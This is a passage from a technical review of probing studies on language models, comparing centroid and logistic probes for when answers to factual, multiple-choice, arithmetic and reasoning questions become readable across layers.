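To choose the onset layer, Rana split the training subjects in half again, built centroids from one half and measured decodability on the other. Rana then applied the half-rise rule to this second curve to find the onset. The test questions were not used in this choice.

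The main curves come from a single train/test split, without K-fold cross-fitting. The error bars come from resampling the test subjects 300 times with the centroids fixed, so they omit uncertainty from the choice of training subjects. Only a check on the near-miss result below uses five folds.

### A jump at one layer

| Model | Layers | Onset layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 47% |
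| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 63% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, decodability rises from 32% to 71% at the onset and peaks at 94%. Noise would have to change the 32% or the 71% by about 20 points to move it across the halfway threshold. With roughly 1,100 facts in the test half, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so cross-fitting would very probably also put the onset at layer 15.

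A 39-point rise in the average at one layer means that at least 39% of the questions went from misread to correctly read at that layer. If the answers had become readable suddenly but at different layers for different questions, the average would have risen smoothly.

The jump is much smaller for sports, and at 90% of the network's depth their decodability is 63% to 90%, depending on the model, compared with 89% to 94% for the other kinds. Sports are the only answers that aren't names, but they also have at most ten candidates, all from one type of question, so Rana can't tell whether the type of word or the small set explains the difference. Because countries are the largest kind, they have the most weight in the pooled curve, and a single onset per model may describe sports questions poorly.

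### What is readable before the jump

Rana ran two controls. The first shuffled the answers among facts of the same kind, giving all wordings of a fact the same shuffled answer. The probe then scored 6% to 8%, in line with chance.

The second control replaced the states with TF-IDF counts of two- to four-character sequences in the question's text, reduced to 256 dimensions. Short sequences suit this task better than whole words because fragments like "-nen" or "-ez" can point to a country even in a surname that never occurred in training. This control scored 11% to 18%.

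Decodability before the jump is 20% to 55%, depending on the model, so the states already contain more information about the answer than the text control captures. Rana calls this a weak trace of the answer, which seems fair at 20% but less so at 55%.

With a chance level of 6% to 8%, the onset rule's halfway threshold can't be higher than 54%, even if the peak is 100%. A main curve that reaches 55% before the jump has therefore already crossed it. The reported onset can still be later than the layer where the main curve crosses the threshold, because it comes from the other curve, whose centroids are less accurate because they use half as many questions.

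The early signal may arise because the model guesses from how a name sounds. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) separated such guesses from real recall. They asked GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models about invented people, about whom the models can't have memorised anything. Thousands of the answers stayed the same when the questions were reworded, so a consistent answer doesn't imply knowledge. They also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, from a dataset widely used to study recall. They judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on surface cues, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

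GPT-2 XL also processed recalled facts differently from guesses based on surface cues. When Saynova and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject, the probability of a recalled answer fell by up to 80%. For guesses, the largest drop was about 20%, in the early to middle layers. Guesses depended more on late feed-forward layers at the last position.

The name-based hints described earlier could therefore account for part of the early signal, including some that the character-based control misses. But the late feed-forward layers suggest that the model may not settle on a guess until later, so the probe could be reading information the model later uses to choose an answer. Separate curves for Rana's three popularity levels would help test whether name-based guessing explains the early signal. If it does, it should account for more of the readable answers among obscure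 subjects.

To explain the jump, Rana cites earlier research on how models retrieve facts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention in GPT-2 and GPT-J on facts the models completed correctly. Blocking the path from the subject to the last position in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the path from the other words had its largest effect in earlier layers, where it lowered the probability by 35% to 45%.

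Before the transfer, the model builds up information at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues applied the output layer to the states there and found that, by the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring tokens were associated with the subject, such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" for "Iron Man". Attention then picks out the word that answers the question.

This is consistent with the answer arriving fairly suddenly at the last position, when attention copies it there. However, Geva and colleagues blocked nine of GPT-2's 48 layers at a time, or five of GPT-J's 28. An effect spread over nearly a fifth of the network would look much the same as one from a single layer, so their experiments don't independently confirm a one-layer jump.

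### Tightness

Decodability depends on the whitening, which Rana refits at every layer. As a check, the paper also reports *tightness*, which uses the unwhitened states. It compares $D_{\text{between}}$, the spread between different answers, with $D_{\text{within}}$, the spread among states with the same answer:

$$\text{tightness}=\frac{\sum_k n_k\,D_{\text{between}}^{(k)}}{\sum_k n_k\,D_{\text{within}}^{(k)}} ,$$

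where $k$ runs over the four kinds of answer and $n_k$ is the number of test questions of each kind. Computing the spreads within each kind stops the difference between, say, sports questions and country questions from inflating the result.

Tightness rises 16- to 25-fold over the layers, depending on the model. The states therefore gather by answer in the original coordinates, and whitening didn't produce the rise in decodability. But tightness keeps growing for about ten layers after the onset, so Rana concludes that the convergence takes much longer than the jump in decodability suggests.

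The two curves can differ because accuracy levels off. Suppose 24 equally common answers have centroids equally far apart, with the same Gaussian noise in every direction. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared distance between centroids divided by the noise variance. Accuracy then rises from 32% to 71% when the ratio grows about 3.3-fold, and from 71% to 94% when it roughly doubles. A further fourfold increase can add at most six points, although the states are still gathering as fast as before.

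Dividing by the spread within answers is necessary because the scale of the states changes with depth. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which tracks concepts through the layers with a similar measure, notes that the raw distance between two centroids is misleading when the states are more spread out at some layers than at others. Both its measure and tightness divide by the total spread in all directions, so neither distinguishes noise along the line between the centroids, which causes errors, from noise in other directions, which is harmless.

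In the earlier example with two layers and two dimensions, the centroids are equally far apart at both layers, with a squared distance of 8. The total noise variance falls from 101 at layer 1 to 2 at layer 2, so the squared distance divided by the noise variance rises about 50-fold, from 0.08 to 4. Yet the best linear probe's accuracy rises only from 84% to 92%, because most of the noise at layer 1 is in a direction the probe can ignore. A large rise in tightness can therefore come from the loss of unrelated variation. Whitening largely removes this problem from decodability, so Rana's two measures are more convincing together than either is alone.

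### Networks trained as classifiers

Rana remarks that "Trained classifiers show no such jump". This refers to He and Su (2022), who studied networks trained from the start to sort images into categories in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*. Logistic probes are also trained classifiers, so a reader could easily take the remark to mean that they give smooth layer curves where centroid probes give sharp ones. But He and Su fitted no probes, so their result can't be used to compare the two kinds of probe on a language model.

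He and Su measured how well each layer separates the categories with a quantity they call *separation fuzziness*:

$$D=\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(SS_w\,SS_b^{+}\right).$$

Here $SS_w$ is the within-class covariance, $SS_b$ is the covariance of the centroids, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The $+$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the centroids don't differ. $SS_b$ has no ordinary inverse because ten centroids differ along at most nine independent directions. Fuzziness is low when the points in each category are close together and far from those in other categories.

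In networks trained on small pictures of clothing, fuzziness fell by nearly the same factor at each layer:

$$D_\ell\approx\rho^{\ell}D_0 .$$

In one 20-layer network, $\rho$ was 0.818, so fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers. Across nine networks, the correlation between layer number and the logarithm of fuzziness was between −0.997 and −1.

Accuracy could rise unevenly even if fuzziness fell evenly, because the relation between them is nonlinear. In the idealised setting with 24 answers, fuzziness is inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, so it must fall 3.3-fold for accuracy to rise from 32% to 71%. That fall would take about six layers in the 20-layer network, but it takes one in Llama-3.1-8B. Rana's contrast therefore seems justified, at least against the 20-layer network.

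The law has limits even for image networks. He and Su measured it on the training images, after long training, and found only a rougher version on new images. The pattern was often unclear without batch normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers. It also weakened when they trained the two halves of a 20-layer network one at a time, freezing the other, although the network still labelled every training image correctly.

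*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) supports the law in a simpler case, networks with no nonlinear steps. It proves that, under certain conditions on how training starts, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation falls at least geometrically from layer to layer. That ratio is close to the reciprocal of tightness. But *Spring Block Theory of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes equal progress across layers as only one of several possibilities. Most of the separation between classes may happen in the early or the late layers, depending on the amount of noise and nonlinearity in training.

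A language model may well behave differently, because the state at the answer position can gain information from other positions at any layer, whereas each layer in the simplest image networks receives the whole output of the previous one. He and Su also tested BERT, an earlier language model, after training it further to label the sentiment of sentences, and the law didn't hold. They suggest that language models learn features of tokens at each layer rather than features of sentences.

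He and Su (2024) later reported a similar regularity for language models that write text, in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They fitted a least-squares readout of the next token at each layer of models including Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. The share of variance it left unexplained fell by a nearly constant factor per layer. This result need not conflict with Rana's jump, because the two curves measure very different things.

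The readout in He and Su's later study predicts the token's number in the vocabulary list, which treats token 5,000 as halfway between tokens 4,000 and 6,000. These numbers have little to do with meaning, although common tokens often have lower ones. The improvement was also small for GPT-1, where a factor of 0.993 per layer reduces the unexplained variance by only about 7% over 12 layers. The study also averages over every token in ordinary text. If different kinds of token become predictable at different depths, the average can be smooth even when citizenship questions have a sharp onset.

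### Whether the centroids follow the answer

A centroid for "Argentina" could represent the answer or something else that questions with this answer have in common. Rana ran several tests to distinguish these possibilities.

The most important test changes the type of question. Centroids built from questions about people's citizenship also identify the country in questions about towns and films. A probe that had only learned what Argentine names look like would have little basis for identifying a film's country. The test doesn't cover sports, because all the questions with sports as answers are of one type. Rana also tested the centroids across different wordings of a question, and concludes that from the onset on, states with the same answer gather near one centroid however the question is worded.

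Another test checks whether the centroids are simply the model's output directions for the answer words. If the state for "Argentina" were the usual state plus that word's unembedding vector, the centroid probe would be a version of the logit lens that takes more computation. Rana removed the part of each state that lies in the span of the answer words' unembedding vectors, then refitted the whitening. As a control, Rana repeated the procedure with a random space of the same size. The probe can read the answer without the output directions, so the states must also encode it in other ways. This matters for comparisons with the logit lens, which reads only the output directions.

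Rana also built centroids by grouping the training questions by their correct answers. This can be a weak test, because these centroids may be very similar to those grouped by the model's chosen answers. Suppose the model answers "Argentina" to 70% of the questions for which that is correct, and spreads its other replies over many countries. The new centroid is then 70% the old one and 30% a mixture that lies near the overall average. It is closer to that average but in roughly the same direction from it, so it can still be used to read the chosen answer.

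The wrongly answered test questions are more informative. Their states sit near the centroid of the answer the model gave. When a model wrongly answers "Chile" to the question about Ponce, its state is in the same region as the states for questions it correctly answers with "Chile". Rana also moved states from one centroid to another, which often changed the reply when done after the onset.

### Near misses

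Some wrong answers are closer to being right than others. Rana calls a wrong answer a *near miss* if the model picks the correct option when the same question is multiple-choice, and a *gap* if it doesn't. The paper then compares three scores for telling them apart:

| Score | What it measures | AUC across models |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid rank | Position of the correct answer's centroid by distance from the state at the onset layer | 0.75–0.82 |
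| Output rank | Position of the correct answer by its probability at the start of the reply | 0.77–0.82 |
| Confidence | Average log-probability of the tokens in the model's own reply | 0.49–0.66 |

The correct answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 to 2 for near misses and 4 to 8 for gaps, depending on the model. Within countries alone, centroid rank had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84 and confidence had one of 0.36 to 0.74, so the difference in rank doesn't come from mixing kinds of answer that have different numbers of candidates. Logistic regressions on three distance measures gave similar results in five-fold cross-validation, with each subject kept in one fold.

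The two ranks have an obvious advantage over confidence because only they use the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Argentina" and the model chooses "Chile", the ranks are computed for "Argentina", while confidence measures only how sure the model was of "Chile". Output rank is a fairer comparison for the centroid, which does about equally well. The centroid gives this information at the onset layer, well before the output.

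A rank near the top may also partly reflect similarity between answers. If the centroids for Argentina and Chile are close together, Argentina will rank near the top for almost any hidden state close to Chile's centroid, whether or not the model encodes anything about Ponce. One could test this by comparing the rank of "Argentina" on the Ponce question with its typical rank on other questions to which the model answered "Chile".

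*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) found that when a model gets a factual question wrong, the correct answer is often readable in the middle of the network, but different methods of reading it succeed on different questions. The study tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters using three methods: the logit lens, a version of it with a fitted correction for each layer, and a trained probe. It counted the correct answer as readable if its first token outscored up to eight other answers to the same type of question. Each token's score was its highest over the middle layers.

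| Reader | Failures with a readable correct answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Corrected logit lens | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |

The control is near the 11% expected from picking one of nine candidates at random, so the first three rows are well above chance. But all three readers agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. In Llama-3.1-8B they agreed on 13%, compared with about 5% if they had been independent. The readers therefore share a signal, but whether a particular wrong answer counts as readable depends heavily on the reader. Rana's near-miss result relies on one kind of centroid probe, so it too could hold on average while a different probe identifies different questions.

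## Logistic probes on multiple choice, arithmetic and reasoning tasks

Rana's questions have answers like "Argentina", which the model writes straight away. Several other probing studies use tasks in which the model has to turn its chosen option into a letter, write a sum digit by digit, or reason in writing before it answers. In these tasks, "the answer" can refer to more than one thing, and each may become readable at a different layer or token.

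### The option and its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) answer multiple-choice questions in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They fitted L2 logistic probes to 90% of the 2,365 four-option questions in ARC-Easy, a school science test, and tested them on the other 10%. They judged the onset of decodability from where the layer curves rise, without a numerical threshold.

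Each prompt gives the question and the options (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (". The opening bracket is the answer position, since the letter comes next. Wong and colleagues also probed earlier tokens, back to the line break after option (D), where the model has just read the last option. Their main probe had four classes, one for each option.

At that line break, the winning option became readable in the middle layers and then less readable in later layers. At the bracket, accuracy stayed low until the late layers, then rose sharply, often close to its maximum.

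During fitting, the letters always ran from A to D, so "the second option" and "B" were the same label, and these curves can't show whether the probe reads the letter or the position. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters in the test prompts and left the options in order. They then scored the same probe, without refitting it, against both the new letter of the chosen option and its place in the list. For example, if the model chose the second option and its letter was now D, the two targets were "D" and "second".

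| Token | Score for the letter | Score for the place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Collapses at every layer | High in the middle layers |
| End of the prompt | Near its maximum in late layers | Collapses |

A random shuffle leaves one letter in four unchanged on average. A probe that reads only the place would therefore score about 25% on letters, which is chance, so we would expect the collapse at the line break. The model seems to choose an option soon after reading the list and to determine its letter only shortly before writing it.

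Because the options kept their order in this test, the early signal is, strictly speaking, a position in the list. Another of the study's probes comes closer to the content by reading the state at the line break after each option and predicting whether the model will choose that option. It uses the same weights for all four options, so favouring one position would do little to improve its accuracy. Its accuracy rose through the middle layers and stayed high. Without refitting, it also ranked the options perfectly on simple questions about the colour of an object, from layer 12 in the Llama model and layer 20 in the Qwen model.

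A researcher who probed only the bracket would find that the letter becomes readable only in late layers, and could miss that the model had picked an option before the word "Answer". The signal at the bracket is more directly linked to the reply, though, since editing states along the probe's directions strongly affected the model's preference between letters there but had almost no effect at the line break.

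### The model's choice and the answer key

Wong and colleagues describe their labels inconsistently, saying in one place that the four-way probe predicts the letter the model outputs and in another that it predicts the correct option. The two labels differ only on questions the model gets wrong, which are probably few on a test this easy.

On harder questions, a probe's accuracy across layers can depend on whether it is trained to predict the correct answer or the model's choice. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a linear probe for each, using the same hidden states from the last token before the model's choice. They scored both probes on test questions but didn't define an onset.

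Llama-3.1-8B answered only 57% of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The answer-key curve rose steadily and levelled off in the later layers. The curve for the model's choice was lower in the earlier layers, then rose more sharply. On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, the answer-key probe and the model picked the same option 98% of the time, so it would hardly matter there which label was used.

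The answer-key probe was right on 76% of the TruthfulQA questions, 20 points more than the model. Park and colleagues conclude that the model holds knowledge it doesn't use. But a probe fitted to an answer key can also learn patterns in the test. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correct option is "undetermined" for about half of the questions. The Llama model chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases and the probes in 38% to 51%. A probe could gain accuracy by learning that this option is often right, without using any other information about the question. A classifier trained only on the text would show how much of the gain comes from such patterns.

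### Sums, digits and carries

Addition suits probing because researchers can generate as many problems as they need and know every intermediate value. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied Gemma 2 2B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. *Addition in Four Movements* mainly studied Llama-3-8B. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model at different stages of its training.

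| | Sun and colleagues | *Addition in Four Movements* | Dalton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | First digit of the model's sum, or of the true sum | True sum, carries and digits | True carries and digits |
| Token | Equals sign | Last token of the prompt | Several, including the last token of the prompt |
| Training and test problems | 560 and 240 | 80% and 20% of 1,000 or more | 125–192 and 116–192 |
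| Rule for emergence | None | Accuracy at or near 100% | None |

Sun and colleagues chose their problems so that the model got the first digit wrong in half of them. A probe that read only the true digit would therefore match the model's digit only half the time. Logistic probes reached about 92% accuracy for the model's digit in the last four or five of the 26 layers, and more than 90% for the true digit, so both digits could be read from the same states. Most of the error detectors that Sun and colleagues built from such probes were more than 90% accurate.

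A probe for the true digit might also do the addition itself, using the two numbers in the prompt. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to read the digits of those numbers at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy. The sum was still unreadable there, so having the numbers was not enough for a probe to add them. However, later layers might rearrange the numbers into a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine a partial and noisy trace of the result.

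In *Addition in Four Movements*, probes reach nearly 100% accuracy on the sum and the carries by layer 19 of 32, but on the individual digits of the sum only after layer 28. With the logit lens, the correct sum first becomes the top token between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. The probe labels are the correct values rather than the model's answers, but the model gets 99.7% of three-digit additions right, so using its answers as labels would give almost the same curves.

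The paper interprets this order as stages of a computation: the model first computes the sum and later represents its digits. The data are also consistent with another explanation. In the sum experiment, the probe had to distinguish sums within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. The last digit was therefore readable by layer 19 in that experiment, but only after layer 28 in the digit experiment.

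The sum experiment had 400 problems for each sum, while the digit experiment had about 100 for each last digit (1,000 in total). The digit experiment also mixed sums from the whole three-digit range, which added variation unrelated to the last digit. Either difference could delay near-perfect accuracy in the digit experiment by several layers, even if the model computes everything at the same depth.

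Dalton had far fewer problems. At the end of the prompt, the probes predicted carries with 71% to 74% accuracy, averaged over the layers, compared with 55% to 57% for always guessing the more common value. They predicted the digits of the result with 23% accuracy, compared with 25% for always guessing the most common digit. Two thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, the digit probes were 19% to 21% accurate.

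The training set for the final version of the model had only 125 problems, because Dalton excluded those on which it never finished reasoning. That is about 12 per digit, and only 17 of the problems had six-digit numbers. To see how much this can matter, take the earlier example of equal noise in 4,096 dimensions, and suppose that a centroid probe has to distinguish ten equally common digits whose means are all 4 apart. Its approximate accuracy is as follows:

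| Training problems per digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12 | 18% |
| 80 | 35% |
| 320 | 59% |
| No limit | 88% |

Twelve problems per digit corresponds to Dalton's smaller training set, so a probe trained on that set could score below Dalton's 25% baseline even on a digit it would read with 88% accuracy given unlimited data. The figures 80 and 320 correspond to the digit and sum experiments in *Addition in Four Movements*.

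That baseline is also hard to interpret. Dalton weighted the training examples so that rare digits counted as much as common ones, which discourages a probe from always guessing the most common digit. With this weighting, a probe that found no signal would probably score below 25%, so even 23% might reflect a weak signal. A probe trained on shuffled labels would be a fairer comparison. Dalton concludes only that a single linear probe doesn't reliably recover the digit.

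Dalton tried to switch carries on or off by pushing the model's states along the carry probe's direction. Even for carries the probe could read, this changed the model's preference for the corresponding sum no more than pushing along random directions did.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether the final answer can already be read before this reasoning starts. They gave five models four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism (for example, a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone).

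Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues took the state at the final colon and labelled it with the answer the model gave after reasoning. They used 500 questions for fitting and 500 for testing. The probe's direction was the difference between the average states for the two answers, so it is an unwhitened centroid probe, not a logistic one. Cox and colleagues didn't define an onset. The table gives the AUC at the best layer.

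| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates these values, but probably not by much. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on separate folds, and the average difference in accuracy on each task was between 0.001 and 0.019.

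The probes also predict the model's choice, not just the correct answer. The smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning. If its errors fell evenly on both answers, a probe that detected only the correct answer would have an AUC of about 0.67, far below the measured 0.988. The probe also doesn't just detect the letter the model replies with, because Cox and colleagues randomised whether A or B meant "yes" and labelled the states by meaning.

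AUC was lowest for logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most on average. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers during the reasoning. That fits the differences between tasks but not the differences between models. On logical deduction, reasoning helped Gemma 2 9B most, by 24 points, yet this model has the highest AUC. Reasoning didn't help Gemma 2 2B at all, and that model has the lowest AUC. This may be because the smaller model often guesses. Cox and colleagues sampled the replies with some randomness, and a probe on an earlier state can't predict a guess that depends on chance.

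They tested whether the direction affects the reply by adding multiples of it to the states at the best layer, at every token after the prompt, on questions the model had answered correctly. Overall, more than half of the answers flipped. Random perpendicular directions of the same length flipped fewer answers in every model and task, but still flipped up to about half at high strengths, as the model's reasoning broke down into guesswork. The advantage over random directions was largest in the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models, which were more robust to random pushes.

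An AI judge examined a sample of 200 steered replies with wrong answers. It found that 47 contained made-up facts that supported the new answer, while 40 had true facts but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Another 108 had both false facts and a conclusion that didn't follow, so more than half of the sample looks more like general confusion than a targeted change of answer.

Cox and colleagues also applied the steering to the tokens in which the model writes its final answer. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from pushing the model directly towards the word for that answer, without changing any earlier decision. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, steering had a negligible effect compared with random directions, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9.

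An answer that a probe can read before the reasoning can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with misleading reasoning, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, even though probes could read those answers almost perfectly beforehand.

Dalton found that answers to addition problems can be unstable too. It cut off written reasoning at various points and asked for the sum immediately. The models could often give the correct sum at the end of the prompt, but accuracy fell once the reasoning began and recovered near its end. In at most 19% of runs, the model gave the correct sum at every cutoff from halfway onward.

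A layer curve for the answer is less informative once the reasoning is complete. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) probed one transformer trained to answer directly and one trained to reason first. In the direct-answer model, the final answer was unreadable in the early layers and most readable near the output. In the other model, it was readable at every layer once the reasoning was in the context, because the model had already worked out most of the answer in the text.

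### What a failed probe can mean

Suppose a probe for the answer is at chance at layer 10. The state may not contain the answer, either because the model hasn't computed it or because the answer is stored at another token, as with the multiple-choice options. The state may also contain the answer in a form the probe can't read, or the probe may have had too few training examples to find it.

Sun and colleagues tried linear regression as well as logistic probes. Linear regression predicts a single number, which is then rounded to the nearest digit. It did badly at every layer, while the logistic probe scored 92% on the same states. Their plots of the states suggest that the model arranges digits in a circle, with 9 next to 0, a form that linear regression can't read.

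The sums in their study begin with a digit from 2 to 9. If these eight digits were at their places on a ten-point circle, with no noise, the best linear regression would be right only for 3, 5, 6 and 8, because the digits aren't in order along any straight line. A logistic probe has separate weights for each digit and would get all eight right.

Logistic probes can also miss information that the state contains. If all ten digits lie on the circle, appear equally often and are labelled odd or even, the even digits and the odd digits both average to the centre of the circle. The two centroids are then identical, so the centroid probe scores 50%. The best weights for the logistic probe are zero, so it also scores 50%. Yet the state identifies the digit exactly, and a ten-way logistic probe would read it without error.

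A learning curve helps detect a shortage of data. If accuracy is clearly higher with all the training questions than with half of them, more questions would probably improve the probe. A low, flat curve is harder to interpret, because a probe with far too little data can stay near chance at both sizes.

A second check is to fit the same probe, on the same questions, to something the state very probably contains. For an addition problem, this could be a digit of one of the numbers in the prompt, which also has ten possible values. If the probe can't read that digit either, its failure to read the result is weak evidence that the result is absent. If it can read the digit, the next step would be to look for a nonlinear encoding of the result, using a more flexible probe with a control task.

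Asking the model for the answer is less conclusive. When Dalton asked for the sum without any reasoning, the two versions of the model were right on 99% and 98% of a set of two- and four-digit additions, although the digit probes had failed at the end of the prompt. These scores don't prove that the digits were in the state at that point, because the model can still attend to every earlier token and computes further as it writes each digit of the sum.

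A held-out score well above its controls shows that information is present, but a probe can score low even when the information is there. We should therefore treat an onset layer as an upper limit, since the information may have reached that token at an earlier layer.

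## Studies that run several readouts on the same states

If an onset layer is only an upper limit, a better probe could find an earlier one. The cleanest way to measure how much earlier would be to fit centroid and logistic probes to the same states at every layer of a language model, cross-fit both, and score both against the chosen answer. Each study below differs from this design. Some label the states with the correct answer instead of the chosen one, some compare probes at a single layer, and some use networks that process images or tables instead of text. They still show how large the gap between two probes can be, which determines how far an onset can move.

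Suppose one probe's layer curve lies above another's, by $g_{\text{onset}}$ points near the onset and $g_{\text{peak}}$ points at the peak. The better probe's half-rise threshold is then higher by $g_{\text{peak}}/2$. If the curve climbs $s$ points per layer, the better probe puts the onset earlier by about

$$\frac{g_{\text{onset}}-\tfrac12\,g_{\text{peak}}}{s}\ \text{layers}.$$

In Gao and colleagues' comparison, tuned logistic probes scored higher than unwhitened centroid probes by 7.2 points on average and by 4.0 points at the best layer. If we use those as the two gaps, the numerator is 5.2 points, which moves the onset by nearly two layers on a curve that climbs 3 points per layer.

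On Rana's curve for Llama-3.1-8B, the onset would move only if the logistic probe led by about 20 points at layer 14. The required lead is smaller in some of Rana's other models, where decodability is already higher just before the jump.

### Centroids against a support vector machine

*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) compares a centroid probe with a fitted linear classifier in 36 models of images, sound and text. For the language models, the task was to predict the next content word in a short children's story from 320 possible words, each with at least 1,000 examples. The label was the word that came next in the story, which is not always the word the model would have chosen.

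The study's centroid probe picked the word whose centroid made the smallest angle with the state, rather than the word whose centroid was nearest. The fitted classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a close relative of the logistic probe. Both used the same 90% of the states for fitting and the same 10% for testing.

| Models | Lead of the SVM | Correlation between the probes |
|---|---|---|
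| 15 image models | 4.7 points | 0.87 |
| 14 language models that predict the next word | 6.3 points | 0.76 |
| 3 audio models | 8.8 points | 0.82 |
| 4 language models that fill in a masked word | 12.1 points | 0.58 |

The last column compares the two probes class by class. A high correlation means that the same classes are easy or hard for both. In the models that fill in masked words, the SVM is better both overall and on particular words. Avidan and colleagues leave the reason open.

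The comparison uses the same states and the same split for each readout, but only one layer per model. For the language models, that was generally the layer where centroids do best, and Gao and colleagues' figures suggest that the gap is wider at other layers.

Avidan and colleagues also tested what causes the centroid probe's mistakes. They took all the states for one word, subtracted the word's centroid, rotated what was left in a random direction, and added the centroid back. This changes the direction of the scatter but not its amount or the position of the centroids. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 54% to 100%.

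The result shows that real states are far from having the equal noise assumed in the earlier worked examples. In Qwen3-8B, a typical state lies about twice as far from its word's centroid as the centroid lies from zero. Around 3.5% of that scatter lies along the direction of the main rival's centroid, roughly 145 times an even share. If the scatter were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, the two centroids would be about 30 standard deviations apart, and the probe would almost never make a mistake.

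The rivals are mostly words with similar meanings or uses, such as "proud" and "glad" for "happy" in Qwen3-32B. Some of the scatter towards them is probably real uncertainty about the next word. If a story could continue with either "happy" or "glad", the state should lie between the two centroids, and no probe can tell which word the writer picked. This may be partly why the SVM gains only six points. If the label were the model's chosen word instead of the writer's, less of the error would be unavoidable, so this gain could be different.

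### New wordings

A fitted probe can lose its advantage when the test questions differ from those used for fitting. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, took 500 medical exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical shorthand, and casual internet language. The researchers asked four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct.

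They fitted an L2 logistic probe and a difference-of-means probe, which is the unwhitened centroid probe for two classes, to the textbook versions of 400 questions. The label was whether the answer was correct, not whether the model said it was correct. For each model, both probes used the layer where the logistic probe had done best on textbook prose. The table gives AUC averaged over the four models, at two token positions.

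| Test style | Logistic, end of question | Means, end of question | Logistic, start of answer | Means, start of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.708 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.566 | 0.685 |
| Casual | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.598 | 0.653 |

At the end of the question, the logistic probe averages 0.721 over all four styles and the difference of means averages 0.724. These averages are close because opposite differences cancel out. The logistic probe is better on the style it was fitted to, and the difference of means is clearly better on clinical notes, the least familiar style for both the probes and the models. Both differences are larger at the start of the answer.

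The textbook row uses only questions left out of the fitting. The other rows at the end of the question use all 500 questions, most of which were in the training data in textbook wording. This overlap didn't create the difference of means' advantage, because on held-out questions alone it led by 0.070 on clinical notes, slightly more than the 0.058 in the table.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the L2 penalty makes the logistic probe depend too much on textbook prose. The theory set out earlier implies the opposite, since a stronger penalty moves a logistic probe closer to the difference of means. With 800 training statements in 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, the states are almost certainly separable, and a weakly penalised probe can use any quirk of textbook style that helps separate them. A heavier penalty would then reduce the gap on clinical notes, which would be easy to test.

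The better probe for a layer curve may therefore depend on how the test questions relate to the training questions. Fitting probes on one wording and testing them on another gives centroids an advantage that they may not have in an ordinary split. If the model represents wording differently at different layers, that advantage will also vary by layer.

A more flexible probe, a neural network with 128 hidden units, raised AUC by only 0.037 on average over the logistic probe at the same layer.

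### Wrong labels

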